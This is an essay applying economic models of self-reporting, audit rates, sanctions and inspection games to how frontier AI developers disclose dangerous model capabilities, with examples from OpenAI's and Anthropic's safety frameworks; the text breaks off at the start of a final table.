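# Economic Models of Self-Reporting and Inspection, Applied to the Disclosure of AI Capabilities

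## Why a developer may not report what its model can do

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some of these models' useful abilities are also dangerous, because a model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Developers therefore run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can carry out a harmful task, such as breaking into a well-protected computer system or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Governments, customers and competitors all have reasons to want the results, but the developer sees them first, and often nobody else sees them.

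Economists and legal scholars have long studied this problem in taxpayers, polluters and cartels, who know the facts but stand to lose by reporting them. They have worked out how often an inspector must check, and how heavy the penalty for hiding information must be, to make honest reporting the better choice. Their findings apply only partly to AI developers, because developers stand to lose different things by reporting truthfully.

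### Thresholds and what they trigger

The practice of tying safeguards to test results dates from 2023. That September, the evaluation nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Under such a policy, a developer states in advance which abilities its current protections can handle, tests for abilities they can't handle, and pauses if any appear before the protections improve. METR considered this a first step and expected that voluntary promises would not be enough to contain the risks.

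Such a document is now usually called a safety framework, and a capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a pause. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

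Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause.

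On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

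Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described some of the burden. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. New security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered.

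On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, just under four weeks after the first warning, the company released the model with strengthened protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The product also lost some value because the limits on Astra's cyber abilities would block some legitimate defensive work, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

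It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI was also responding to a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but not Astra. The company gave both the threshold and the incident as reasons for slowing down, and did not give a monetary figure for either.

Caution does not always hurt a developer in the market. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model, the first large stage of building one, by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped. The jump is only weak evidence about how much the delay hurt Anthropic with customers or against rivals. But over the longer run, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei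 (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He is not a neutral witness, but the economic models require the kind of loss he describes.

### Tester, reporter and interested party

The company that would bear these burdens also decides whether they apply. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development or deployment. Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review, but it commits to a full outside review only when it has concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and its own officers or governing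 bodies judge that the public version of the report omits information an outside researcher would need. (The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of these bodies, can also request a review.) So if Anthropic finds that its models are below the threshold, that finding does not automatically get an outside review.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar in this respect. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends the safeguards.

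A developer may underreport what its model can do even without bad faith, because thresholds leave room for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence is this uncertain, a company can lean toward the reading that burdens it less without lying. Outsiders may also read the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to private data, judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

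### Three ways to depart from a truthful report

A developer whose model is above a capability threshold can fail to report this truthfully in three ways, which call for different remedies.

- **A false report.** The developer tests the model, finds the capability, and states that the model is below the threshold. Its own records contradict the statement, so an auditor who obtains those records can prove the lie.
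- **Silence.** The developer has the same test result and tells nobody, or publishes a document that omits it. The records still exist, but there is no statement for them to contradict. An enforcer can act only if the developer had a duty to speak.
- **Not finding out.** The developer runs no test, or a weak one. It can then say, truthfully, that it has found no dangerous capability.

A weak test can miss what a model can do, because a capability evaluation only shows what the model did under particular conditions. The model may do much better with better prompts, tools or more attempts. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and they call testing too weakly to reveal that ability "under-elicitation". Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of independent attempts, and the threshold is a 50% success rate. With one attempt per task, it scores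 10% and passes as safe. With 20 attempts, the same model has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). If an attacker can recognise the successful attempt, the second figure is a better measure of the danger.

Under-elicitation also happens by accident. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, among them best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts, as in the example) and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it had begun tracking such gaps. An outsider who saw only the scores could not have known whether the omission was accidental or deliberate. Penalizing every weak test would therefore punish honest mistakes, but if no weak tests were penalized, developers could deliberately test weakly to avoid reporting a capability.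 Penalties for lying do not cover under-elicitation, the third departure, and a duty to disclose test results can make it more attractive.

### Who might receive a report

"Reporting" can mean a developer telling a regulator in confidence, telling the public, telling rival developers, or giving an outside evaluator access to its files. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to sort these out, proposed that only governments receive commercially sensitive details, such as how a developer trains its models and what it is training next. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and information about safety incidents and safeguards. A developer would receive this information only if it also contributed.

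They also listed why developers might stay out of such a scheme. Reports could leak intellectual property, damage a developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and a developer that joined alone would carry risks its competitors avoided. For most of these they had a remedy in mind:

- anonymised reports to other developers and experts;
- up-front payments that a developer gets back gradually as it takes part in good faith;
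- a safe harbour, meaning a legal rule that protects a party from penalties if it meets stated conditions;
- legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

It lists levers but doesn't quantify them. The economic models can be used to calculate how large a sanction would have to be and how often anyone would have to check.

How much a developer loses by disclosing a capability depends partly on who it tells. OpenAI told the whole world about Astra, including its competitors, on a day's notice. A confidential filing would have given away less. Anthropic's public Risk Reports fall in between, since the company may redact trade secrets and hazardous details but promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Outside evaluators may see more than the public does. Amodei describes evaluators embedded in his company with access like that of employees. But evaluators may not be free to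 publish all they see. METR wrote its review under an agreement that let Anthropic redact non-public information.

### Private information, expected value and equilibrium

The analysis below relies mainly on three concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Private information is something that one party knows and another does not. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models are above a danger threshold, and that each developer knows whether its own model is, while the inspector knows only the overall rate. If every developer reports truthfully, the inspector learns which models are dangerous. If half of the 30 developers with dangerous models claim to be below the threshold, the inspector receives 85 reports that a model is below it, of which 15, or about 18%, are false. If all 30 make that claim, every report is the same, and the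 inspector still knows only that each model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Concealment therefore also harms honest developers, because their true reports become harder to believe.

Expected value is the average result of a gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 400 has an expected loss of 40. The basic models assume that a developer compares options by this average, but a company that feared ruin would rather lose 40 for certain than take the gamble.

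In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs, but the outcome need not be good. Suppose two developers are each willing to report if the other does, but afraid of losing customers if they report alone. Both reporting is an equilibrium, and so is neither reporting. Kolt and colleagues had this problem in mind when they wrote about developers wanting assurances about their competitors.

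Anthropic's policy on pausing has changed in a similar way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version promised a pause if safeguards lagged behind capabilities. The February 2026 version replaced that promise. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model above the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In a truthful equilibrium, every developer does best by reporting honestly, given what the inspector and the other developers do.

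The models need only five quantities.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | reporting cost | everything a developer bears if it truthfully reports a capability: safeguards, delay, lost secrecy and any reduced sanction | 100 |
| p | audit probability | the chance that an inspector checks a developer's report, or its silence | varies |
| d | detection rate | the chance that an audit finds a concealed capability that is there | varies |
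| f | false alarm rate | the chance that an audit wrongly finds concealment by an honest developer | varies |
| s | maximum sanction | the largest loss that an enforcer can impose on a developer it catches concealing | 400 |

The running example also assumes a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold. The units are arbitrary and the values are illustrative, and nobody has measured r for a real developer. The calculations depend mostly on how the quantities compare, and here the worst penalty is four times the cost of honesty. A developer that always tests and tells the truth expects to pay 0.3 × 100 = 30 per model before it knows the result. Whether it would rather conceal depends on how r compares with the expected penalty for concealing.

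Only costs that a developer would avoid by concealing a capability count toward r. A company that would install the same safeguards either way loses only secrecy, and perhaps some time, by reporting, so its r does not include the cost of those safeguards.

### Where the offence lies

A factory owner who reports an illegal spill confesses to an offence, as does a cartel member who goes to the authorities. In both cases the enforcer sets the full penalty and the reduced penalty for coming forward, so it can make reporting less damaging to the offender by forgiving more of the penalty.

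A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has usually broken no law, and may have built just the more capable model it set out to build. The enforcer punishes concealment, so an honest report leaves little to forgive unless it also discloses an earlier breach, such as a missed deadline or an unreported incident. Most of r, the developer's cost of reporting, consists of safeguards and delay. A regulator that waived those to encourage reporting would give up the protection for which it wanted the report. It has more freedom to keep a report confidential, which spares the developer the cost of informing its rivals.

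## Self-reporting when the audit rate is fixed in advance

The simplest models of self-reporting assume that the regulator announces an audit rate and commits to it, even when audits find nothing. Real inspectors may be tempted to stop auditing, but assuming they don't makes the calculations much easier to follow.

### Probability times penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Deterrence then depends on both the chance of punishment and its size, and an enforcer can trade one against the other. In an example from *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 1998), a 25% chance of a $4,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $1,000 on average. They deter equally if offenders are risk-neutral,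 meaning they care only about the average, but the larger fine lets the enforcer spend much less on detection.

Becker concluded from this reasoning that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of punishment with an enormous punishment. But an enforcer can't take more than an offender has, so later models include a maximum sanction, s. Offenders may also not be risk-neutral. Becker cited estimates from US state data on seven felonies, in which the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the severity of punishment. In his framework, this means that the offenders preferred risk. Evidence about felons is a poor guide to the preferences of an AI company, but a developer with the same taste for risk would conceal at some audit rates that would keep a risk-neutral developer honest.

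In the running example, with r = 100 and s = 400, a developer that conceals a capability expects to lose p × 400, where p is the audit rate. At an audit rate of 10%, the expected loss is 40, which is less than r, so the developer does better by concealing. At 25%, it is 100, and a risk-neutral developer gains nothing by concealing. Both figures assume that an audit always finds a concealed capability. If audits sometimes miss it, the inspector has to audit more often to deter concealment equally well.

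### How a confession saves audits

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends Becker's model by letting offenders report themselves instead of waiting to see whether they are caught.

Suppose 1,000 factories could each gain by dumping waste, some more than others. The authority inspects each factory with 25% probability, and a factory caught dumping pays a fine of 400. The expected fine for dumping is therefore 100, so a factory dumps if it would gain at least that much. Say 300 do. The authority makes 250 inspections, catches 75 dumpers and collects 30,000 in fines.

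Suppose the authority lets a factory that admits to dumping pay r immediately and avoid inspection. A dumper reports if r is at most ps, the expected penalty for staying silent. (Kaplow and Shavell assume that people tell the truth when the two are equal.) If the authority sets r at 100, all 300 dumpers report. Dumping costs as much as before, so the same factories dump, and the fines still add up to 30,000. But the authority now has to inspect only a quarter of the 700 factories that claim to be clean, which takes 175 inspections instead of 250.

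If r were above 100, nobody would report, and the outcome would be the same as without self-reporting. If r were below 100, the authority could inspect less often and still get every report. The best scheme therefore has r = ps. The discount for confessing should then be s − ps, or 300 out of 400 in the example, and should be larger when the chance of getting caught is smaller. In the working-paper version of their article, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) observed that actual discounts are often modest even where an offender who keeps quiet would probably escape.

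Reporting has a further advantage for parties that dislike risk. Take a firm with wealth of 625 that values wealth by its square root, so each additional unit matters less than the one before. A 25% chance of losing 400 gives it an average utility of 0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 15 = 22.5, the same as having 506.25 for certain. The firm would therefore pay up to 118.75 to avoid a gamble whose average cost is only 100. The authority can charge that much for a confession without deterring the firm from reporting, or charge less and share the benefit with the firm.

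Self-reporting also adds costs, because the authority has to process a payment from every offender instead of only from those it catches. If an inspection costs 10 and the authority inspects 25% of the time, each confession saves it 2.5 on average. But each confession also adds 75% of the cost of processing a payment, because the authority would otherwise have collected that payment only a quarter of the time. Confessions therefore stop saving money once processing a payment costs more than about 3.3. Malik (1993), who worked on pollution independently of Kaplow and Shavell, found a similar trade-off between fewer audits and more frequent penalties.

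How much work self-reporting saves also depends on how the enforcer inspects. Kaplow and Shavell point out that police officers watching a road for speeding must be there whether or not some drivers confess in advance. The same would be true of evaluators stationed permanently inside an AI company. Reports save work when the inspector examines one party at a time, for instance by requesting a developer's test records and rerunning some of the tests.

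### Cleaning up, and the cost of hiding

In the factory example, the waste stays where it is. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, considered violations that can still be put right. A firm that conceals its violation cleans up only if the authority catches it, while a firm that reports always cleans up. If 300 firms dump waste and the authority inspects 25% of them, 75 sites are cleaned up when every firm conceals and 300 when every firm reports. Innes also found that reporting allows the government to threaten heavier penalties for firms that stay silent without having to impose them if the threat works. The government can then inspect less often.

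This is closer to the case of AI than the original model. Knowing about a dangerous capability is useful mostly because somebody can then secure the model, restrict access to it or delay its release. Suppose 30 of 100 models are above a threshold and the regulator audits a quarter of the models. If all 30 developers conceal the capability, about 7 or 8 of their models get safeguards, whereas all 30 do if the developers report it.

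Concealment can also be expensive. Innes examined this cost in a 2001 follow-up article on violators who spend effort avoiding detection. A developer might keep sensitive results out of writing, restrict them to a few employees or split a test among teams so that none sees the whole result. These measures cost money, produce nothing useful and make an audit less likely to succeed. A developer that intends to report has no reason to take them.

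### Several levels of capability

Under a framework with several thresholds, such as OpenAI's, a developer whose model reaches the Critical threshold could report only that it reaches High. An audit rate that deters outright denial may not deter such understatement.

A second model by Kaplow and Shavell fits this situation. People can commit acts of different seriousness, and each person reports which act, if any, they committed. Anyone who reports act i pays rᵢ, and the authority then audits that report with probability pᵢ. A person whose report is true pays nothing more, while a liar caught by the audit pays enough to bring their total loss to the maximum sanction, s.

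Suppose a developer's true tier is the most expensive to report, at a cost of R. If the developer files a report for a cheaper tier, it bears that tier's cost, rᵢ, for certain. With probability pᵢ it also loses the rest of the maximum sanction, s − rᵢ. The lie doesn't pay if

rᵢ + pᵢ(s − rᵢ) ≥ R.

Solving for the lowest audit rate that meets this condition gives

pᵢ = (R − rᵢ) / (s − rᵢ).

The formula uses only the highest reporting cost because the developer in the top tier gains the most from a false report. An audit rate that deters that developer from reporting falsely also deters developers in lower tiers.

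In this example, reporting the three tiers costs 0, 40 and 100, and s = 400. The table shows the resulting audit rates and what each report would cost a developer whose model really belongs in the high or middle tier.

| Report filed | Audit rate | Expected loss if the model is really high-tier | Expected loss if it is really middle-tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (cost 0) | 100/400 = 25% | 0 + 25% × 400 = 100 | 0 + 25% × 400 = 100 |
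| Middle (cost 40) | 60/360 = 16.7% | 40 + 16.7% × 360 = 100 | 40 (the truth) |
| High (cost 100) | 0% | 100 (the truth) | 100 |

The high-tier developer loses 100 whichever report it files, so it gains nothing by lying. The middle-tier developer loses 40 by telling the truth and 100 by lying in either direction. The low-tier developer loses nothing by telling the truth, so it has no reason to lie.

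If 70 of 100 models are low-tier, 20 middle-tier and 10 high-tier, the regulator does about 21 audits on average, 17.5 of low reports and 3.3 of middle ones. Auditing each of the 100 developers with a 25% probability would take 25 audits on average. The saving is not large in this example, but it comes from not auditing the developers who have admitted the most.

The regulator never audits a report of the most dangerous capability, because audits in this model only check whether a report is true, and a developer that has accepted the highest cost has nothing to hide. A regulator would still want to inspect the developer's safeguards. The result also assumes that nobody gains by exaggerating. If investors rewarded a company for announcing a frightening model, the regulator would have to audit reports of highly dangerous capabilities too.

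A more practical weakness is that the model assumes the high-tier developer is honest, although the table shows that it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, the auditor commits to audit rates, and the people it audits then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor.

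The difference can be large. In one of their examples, two types of applicant for a benefit are equally common, and the low type can claim to be the high type. At an audit rate of exactly 25%, the low type is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, but the auditor's payoff per applicant is 1.875 if it tells the truth and 0.25 if it lies. Auditing slightly more often makes the low type prefer the truth, at almost no cost to the auditor. With three tiers, raising the audit rate for low reports from 25% to 26% would raise the cost of falsely reporting low from 100 to 104, and an 18% rate for middle reports would bring the cost of falsely reporting middle to about 105. A regulator that didn't know r precisely would want a much wider margin.

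### Checking the reports that favour the reporter

Economists had already found this pattern in lending and taxation. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, studied situations in which people know what they own but anyone else has to pay to find out. He used this to explain why simple debt is so common. A borrower who repays in full gives the lender no reason to examine her accounts. But if she reports that she can't repay, the lender has to consider that she might be lying to save money.

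Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) analyses a collector who wants a payment from someone whose wealth the collector does not know. Under the efficient schemes, people who report more wealth pay more and are audited less often. Kaplow and Shavell note that the auditing literature generally agrees on this, and also that efficient schemes impose the maximum penalty for lying and none for telling the truth.

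Whether a report deserves suspicion depends on what the reporter stands to gain. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards will understate what its model can do, while a researcher who wants recognition will overstate a finding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes independent checks on a fixed share of research claims in its second and third tiers, chosen by lottery. A rule that checked only the upper tiers would target the wrong capability reports, because it would examine developers that had admitted to finding something and ignore those that claimed to have found nothing.

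The lottery is a good idea for both. Suppose the regulator audited every low report. With s = 400, a high-tier developer that filed one would lose 400 to avoid a cost of 100, four times the loss needed to deter it. Auditing a quarter of the low reports is enough, so if 70 honest developers file them, the regulator needs 17.5 audits on average instead of 70. The developers must not be able to predict which reports the regulator will audit, because those that expected no audit would lie.

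A regulator that lacks the resources even for this should concentrate its audits on some developers instead of auditing everyone less. In the earlier example with a single threshold, 30 of 100 developers have a model above it. If the regulator can carry out only 10 audits and spreads them over all 100 developers, concealment has an expected cost of 40, all 30 conceal, and the audits find about three of them. The regulator could instead announce that it will cover only 57 developers, for example those with the most computing power, and audit a quarter of their below-threshold reports. About 17 of these developers have a model above the threshold and will report it. The other 40 will truthfully report that they don't, and auditing a quarter of them takes the same 10 audits. About 13 dangerous models remain hidden among the developers outside the scheme, but the regulator learns of 17 instead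 of three.

*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models how the US tax agency should audit company profits and has a similar result. Under the best policy, the profit reports that the agency audits are truthful, so any understated ones go unaudited.

Rewards can reduce the number of audits further. Border and Sobel's schemes include rebates after an audit. In the three-tier example, the regulator could require a deposit of 20 with every low report. A liar would then lose 20 if it wasn't audited and 400 if it was, so an audit rate of 21% would be enough to bring its expected loss to 100. To avoid charging honest developers, the regulator would pay 95 to each one that passed an audit, which would offset their deposits on average. The deposit resembles the refundable up-front payments that Kolt and colleagues suggested.

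Kaplow and Shavell leave rewards out because governments rarely pay people for not breaking the law. Mookherjee and Png (1989), whom they cite, set no limit on rewards and relied on people's dislike of risk to keep the rewards within bounds. Even so, a regulator might find it hard to justify paying AI companies for telling the truth.

### When the maximum sanction is too low

Every calculation so far has used a maximum sanction, s, four times the cost of reporting, R. The required audit rate for a low report is R/s, so it rises quickly as s falls. With R = 100, the rate is 10% if s is 1,000, 25% if s is 400, 50% if s is 200 and 100% if s is 100.

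If the most a developer can lose is 80, no audit rate will make a high-tier developer report truthfully, and the formula gives an impossible rate of 125%. Telling the truth costs the developer 100, while filing a low report costs it only 80 even if an audit is certain. Claiming the middle tier also costs it at most 80, because it bears that tier's cost of 40 and the regulator can take only another 40 before reaching the maximum. Better tests and more inspectors would not help, because the developer would lie even if it were sure that the regulator would find out.

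The middle-tier developer is easier to keep honest because reporting truthfully costs it only 40. Auditing half of the low reports is enough to deter it from lying, even with a maximum sanction of 80. If more dangerous capabilities require more expensive safeguards, a low maximum sanction will fail first for the most dangerous models. The regulator might receive accurate reports about moderately dangerous models and wrongly conclude that the system was working.

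Kaplow and Shavell avoid this problem because, in their model, the authority chooses r, and r can't be larger than s. They also assume that the maximum sanction is at least as large as the harm, and suggest that it may represent everything the offender owns. Both assumptions may fail for frontier AI. Safeguards and delay may cost more than the law allows a regulator to take, and a misused model could do more damage than its developer is worth.

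One remedy is to let the regulator impose the safeguards when it discovers a concealed model. If the law caps the fine at 80, then s is 80. If the regulator can also make the developer bear the full reporting cost of 100, then s rises to 180, and auditing about 56% of low reports is enough. In practice s would be somewhat lower, because the developer has already used the model without safeguards and can't give back the time it gained.

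Personal penalties are another way to raise s. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the threat of prison for concealing an offence makes reporting more attractive, and nobody goes to prison if everybody reports. That result depends on accurate audits. If inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse honest people, some of them will be punished, and Kaplow and Shavell accept that a lower penalty may then be better.

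A penalty's effect on self-reporting depends on what it punishes. A higher penalty for concealment encourages truthful reporting, but a higher fine for the violation itself makes concealment more attractive, because that fine is part of r, the amount a firm pays when it reports truthfully. In *Truth or Consequences*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) tried to explain why so many firms comply with pollution standards even though the expected penalties are low. They added a duty to self-report and a power of enforcement to the usual model, and found that lower fines for exceeding the standard could, under plausible conditions, increase compliance.

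A penalty can also make lies smaller without eliminating them. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) models a company that must declare what share of its AI system's use falls in each context, some riskier than others. An auditor tests the system on the declared mix, so the company can make the test easier to pass by exaggerating the share of safe uses. The regulator then compares the declaration with actual traffic and charges a penalty that increases with the square of the error.

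In this model, the size of the company's best lie can't exceed the square root of V/λ, where V is the value of certification and λ is the scale of the penalty. With two contexts, V = 100 and λ = 400, the company can misstate the share of safe uses by at most 35 percentage points. This limit falls gradually as the penalty rises, with no cliff like the one between 80 and 100, but reducing it to 3.5 points takes a penalty a hundred times as large. The scheme also can't check a declaration about a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet, because there is no traffic to compare it with.

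### How much leniency can take off the reporting cost

Most of what an AI developer loses by reporting comes from safeguards and delay, which a reduced sanction can't remove. This limits how far a regulator with a weak maximum sanction or few inspectors can follow the standard advice to reduce the losses from reporting.

Suppose the developer's reporting cost of 100 consists of 70 for safeguards and delay, 20 for lost secrecy, and 10 for a sanction on an earlier breach, such as a missed deadline. This hypothetical split shows what a regulator has to give up at each step.

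| What the regulator gives up | Reporting cost (r) | Audit rate needed with s = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 25% |
| The sanction for the earlier breach | 90 | 22.5% |
| That sanction, and publication of the report | 70 | 17.5% |
| Both of these, and half of the safeguards and delay | 35 | 8.75% |

Fully forgiving the earlier breach barely changes the audit rate. Keeping the report confidential changes it more, but customers and outside researchers then learn nothing. Once the regulator has done both, it can lower the audit rate further only by accepting less protection.

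Waiving some of the safeguards and delay to get developers to report can be worthwhile. Suppose a regulator can audit only 10% of below-threshold reports, which makes the expected penalty for concealment 40. Even with confidentiality and forgiveness, reporting costs 70, so all 30 developers with dangerous models conceal them, and the regulator finds three. If it waives half of the safeguards and delay, reporting costs 35 and all 30 report. Thirty half-protected models may well be better than three fully protected ones and 27 with no protection. But raising the audit rate to 17.5% would get all 30 developers to report with full safeguards. This would take only about 12 audits instead of 10, because the 30 developers that report don't need auditing. A regulator that can fund two more audits should do so before it waives any safeguards.

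A waiver also affects which models developers build. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, r works like a tax on the harmful act, so people commit the act if they gain more from it than r. Suppose a developer expects a model to be worth 60 before the cost of safeguards. It would build the model at r = 35 but not at r = 100. Too much leniency may bring the regulator more honest reports but also lead developers to build a larger number of dangerous models.

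A subsidy would avoid the loss of protection. If the government contributed 30 toward the safeguards, for example by providing secure computing facilities, the developer's cost would fall from 70 to 40 and it would install all of them. An audit rate of 10% would then be just enough. But the subsidy would encourage companies to build such models, and taxpayers would pay for precautions that companies might reasonably have to fund themselves.

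The regulator could also offer fewer audits in future. Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* found that firms look for, disclose and correct accidental violations more often when the reward is more lenient enforcement later. This leniency leaves safeguards in place. Under some conditions, however, disclosure replaces deliberate compliance. For AI, lighter audits would also make it easier for a developer to conceal its next model. A developer would therefore gain by reporting a minor capability this year to earn a lower audit rate next year.

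Cartel enforcement has a stronger form of leniency. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, studied groups of offenders in which each member's discount depends on how early he or she reports. The members race to report, which speeds up detection and strengthens deterrence. This requires several parties that know about the same offence and could each be punished for it. A developer that has tested its own model may be the only party that knows the result. A testing contractor or business partner might report it first, but the developer has less reason to fear this than a cartel member has to fear the other members.

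These calculations use one value of r for every developer in a tier, but r will vary. A company that is weeks ahead of its rivals loses more from a delay than one that is a year behind. Suppose half the developers have a reporting cost of 60 and the other half 140. The average is still 100, but an audit rate of 25% persuades only the first half to report. The regulator needs a rate of 35% to persuade them all, so it has to set the rate for the developers with the highest cost. It can't rely on developers to report their own costs accurately, because each has an incentive to give whichever answer brings it fewer audits or more leniency.

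The small number of frontier developers makes the problem easier in one respect. Tax agencies audit at random because they can't examine millions of people, but an AI regulator could perhaps audit every major model. A maximum sanction slightly above the highest reporting cost would then be enough. In the example with unequal costs, the sanction would be a little more than 140, compared with 400 when the regulator audits only 35% of reports.

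## When the inspector decides afterwards whether to audit

If the threat of audits makes developers report honestly, the regulator can be left with no reason to carry the audits out. In the running example, a regulator that audits slightly more than 25% of silent developers gets all 30 developers with dangerous models to report. (A "silent" developer is any that reports no capability above the threshold, whether it says nothing or files a false denial.) The other 70 have nothing to report, so each audit costs money and finds nothing. A regulator that chooses its audits after the reports arrive would therefore rather save the money. But developers can anticipate this, and if they expect no audits, those with dangerous models conceal what their models can do.

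### Inspection games

Game theorists studied this problem during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms control agreements. They modeled it as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who may gain by secretly breaking a rule. In the early work of Dresher and Kuhn, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), one side plans to violate an arms reduction treaty while the other plans its inspections. By 2002, when Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, researchers had also applied these games to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

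In Dresher's 1962 model, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The inspectee can count the visits and breaks the rule at most once. Suppose there are two years and one inspection, and the inspectee gains 1 from a violation that the inspector misses and loses 1 from a violation that she catches. If she always came in the same year, he would violate in the other.

The formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) imply that the inspector should inspect in the first year with a probability of one third. An inspectee who violates at once then gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting also gains him 1/3 on average, because there is a one-third chance that the inspector uses up her visit in the first year and cannot inspect in the second.

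Dresher treated the inspector's loss as the inspectee's gain. Maschler (1966) pointed out that a caught violation is bad for both, since the inspector wanted the rule kept. He also let the inspector announce a randomised schedule and commit to it, which the literature calls inspector leadership. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a caught one. Without commitment, she still inspects in the first year with probability one third, and the inspectee violates in that year with probability two thirds. The chance of at least one violation over the two years is 78%. If she commits to the same schedule, the inspectee obeys as long as the inspection is unused, and that chance falls to 33%.

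The inspectee gains 1/3 whether or not he obeys. Von Stengel explains that he obeys because the inspector could always make obeying the better choice by inspecting very slightly more often. An inspector who hasn't committed in advance can't do this credibly, because once she is sure that he will obey, she prefers not to inspect.

### Deriving the audit rate and the concealment rate

The same reasoning applies to a developer that may stay silent about a dangerous model. Applying it requires knowing what an audit costs the inspector and how much the inspector values catching a concealed model, neither of which the committed-audit models require. If an audit costs a fifth of what a catch is worth, auditing is worthwhile only when more than 20% of silent developers are hiding a dangerous model.

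No predictable behaviour is stable here. If all 30 developers with dangerous models conceal them, 30% of the silent developers are hiding something, so the inspector audits everyone. Concealment then costs 400 instead of 100, so all 30 report. Once nobody is hiding anything, the inspector stops auditing, and all 30 conceal again.

The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side randomizes between its two options. Each side will do this only if it is indifferent between them.

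- A developer with a dangerous model is indifferent if the expected penalty equals the reporting cost: p × s = r. The audit rate is therefore r/s = 100/400 = 25%.
- The inspector is indifferent if exactly 20% of the silent developers are concealing. If x developers conceal, then x/(70 + x) = 0.2, so x = 17.5, or about 58% of the 30.

In general, if π is the share of models above the threshold and k is the cost of an audit divided by the value of a catch, the share of dangerous models that developers conceal is

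[(1 − π)/π] × [k/(1 − k)].

Neither r nor s appears in this formula. The developer's costs and penalties determine how often the inspector audits, while the inspector's costs and rewards determine how often developers conceal. (Nobody has to toss a coin. Among many developers, it is enough that about 58% of those with something to hide decide to hide it.)

The table shows what follows from changing one assumption at a time, for 100 models.

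| Case | Silent developers audited | Dangerous models concealed | Concealed models that escape audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 25% | 17.5 of 30 | 13.1 |
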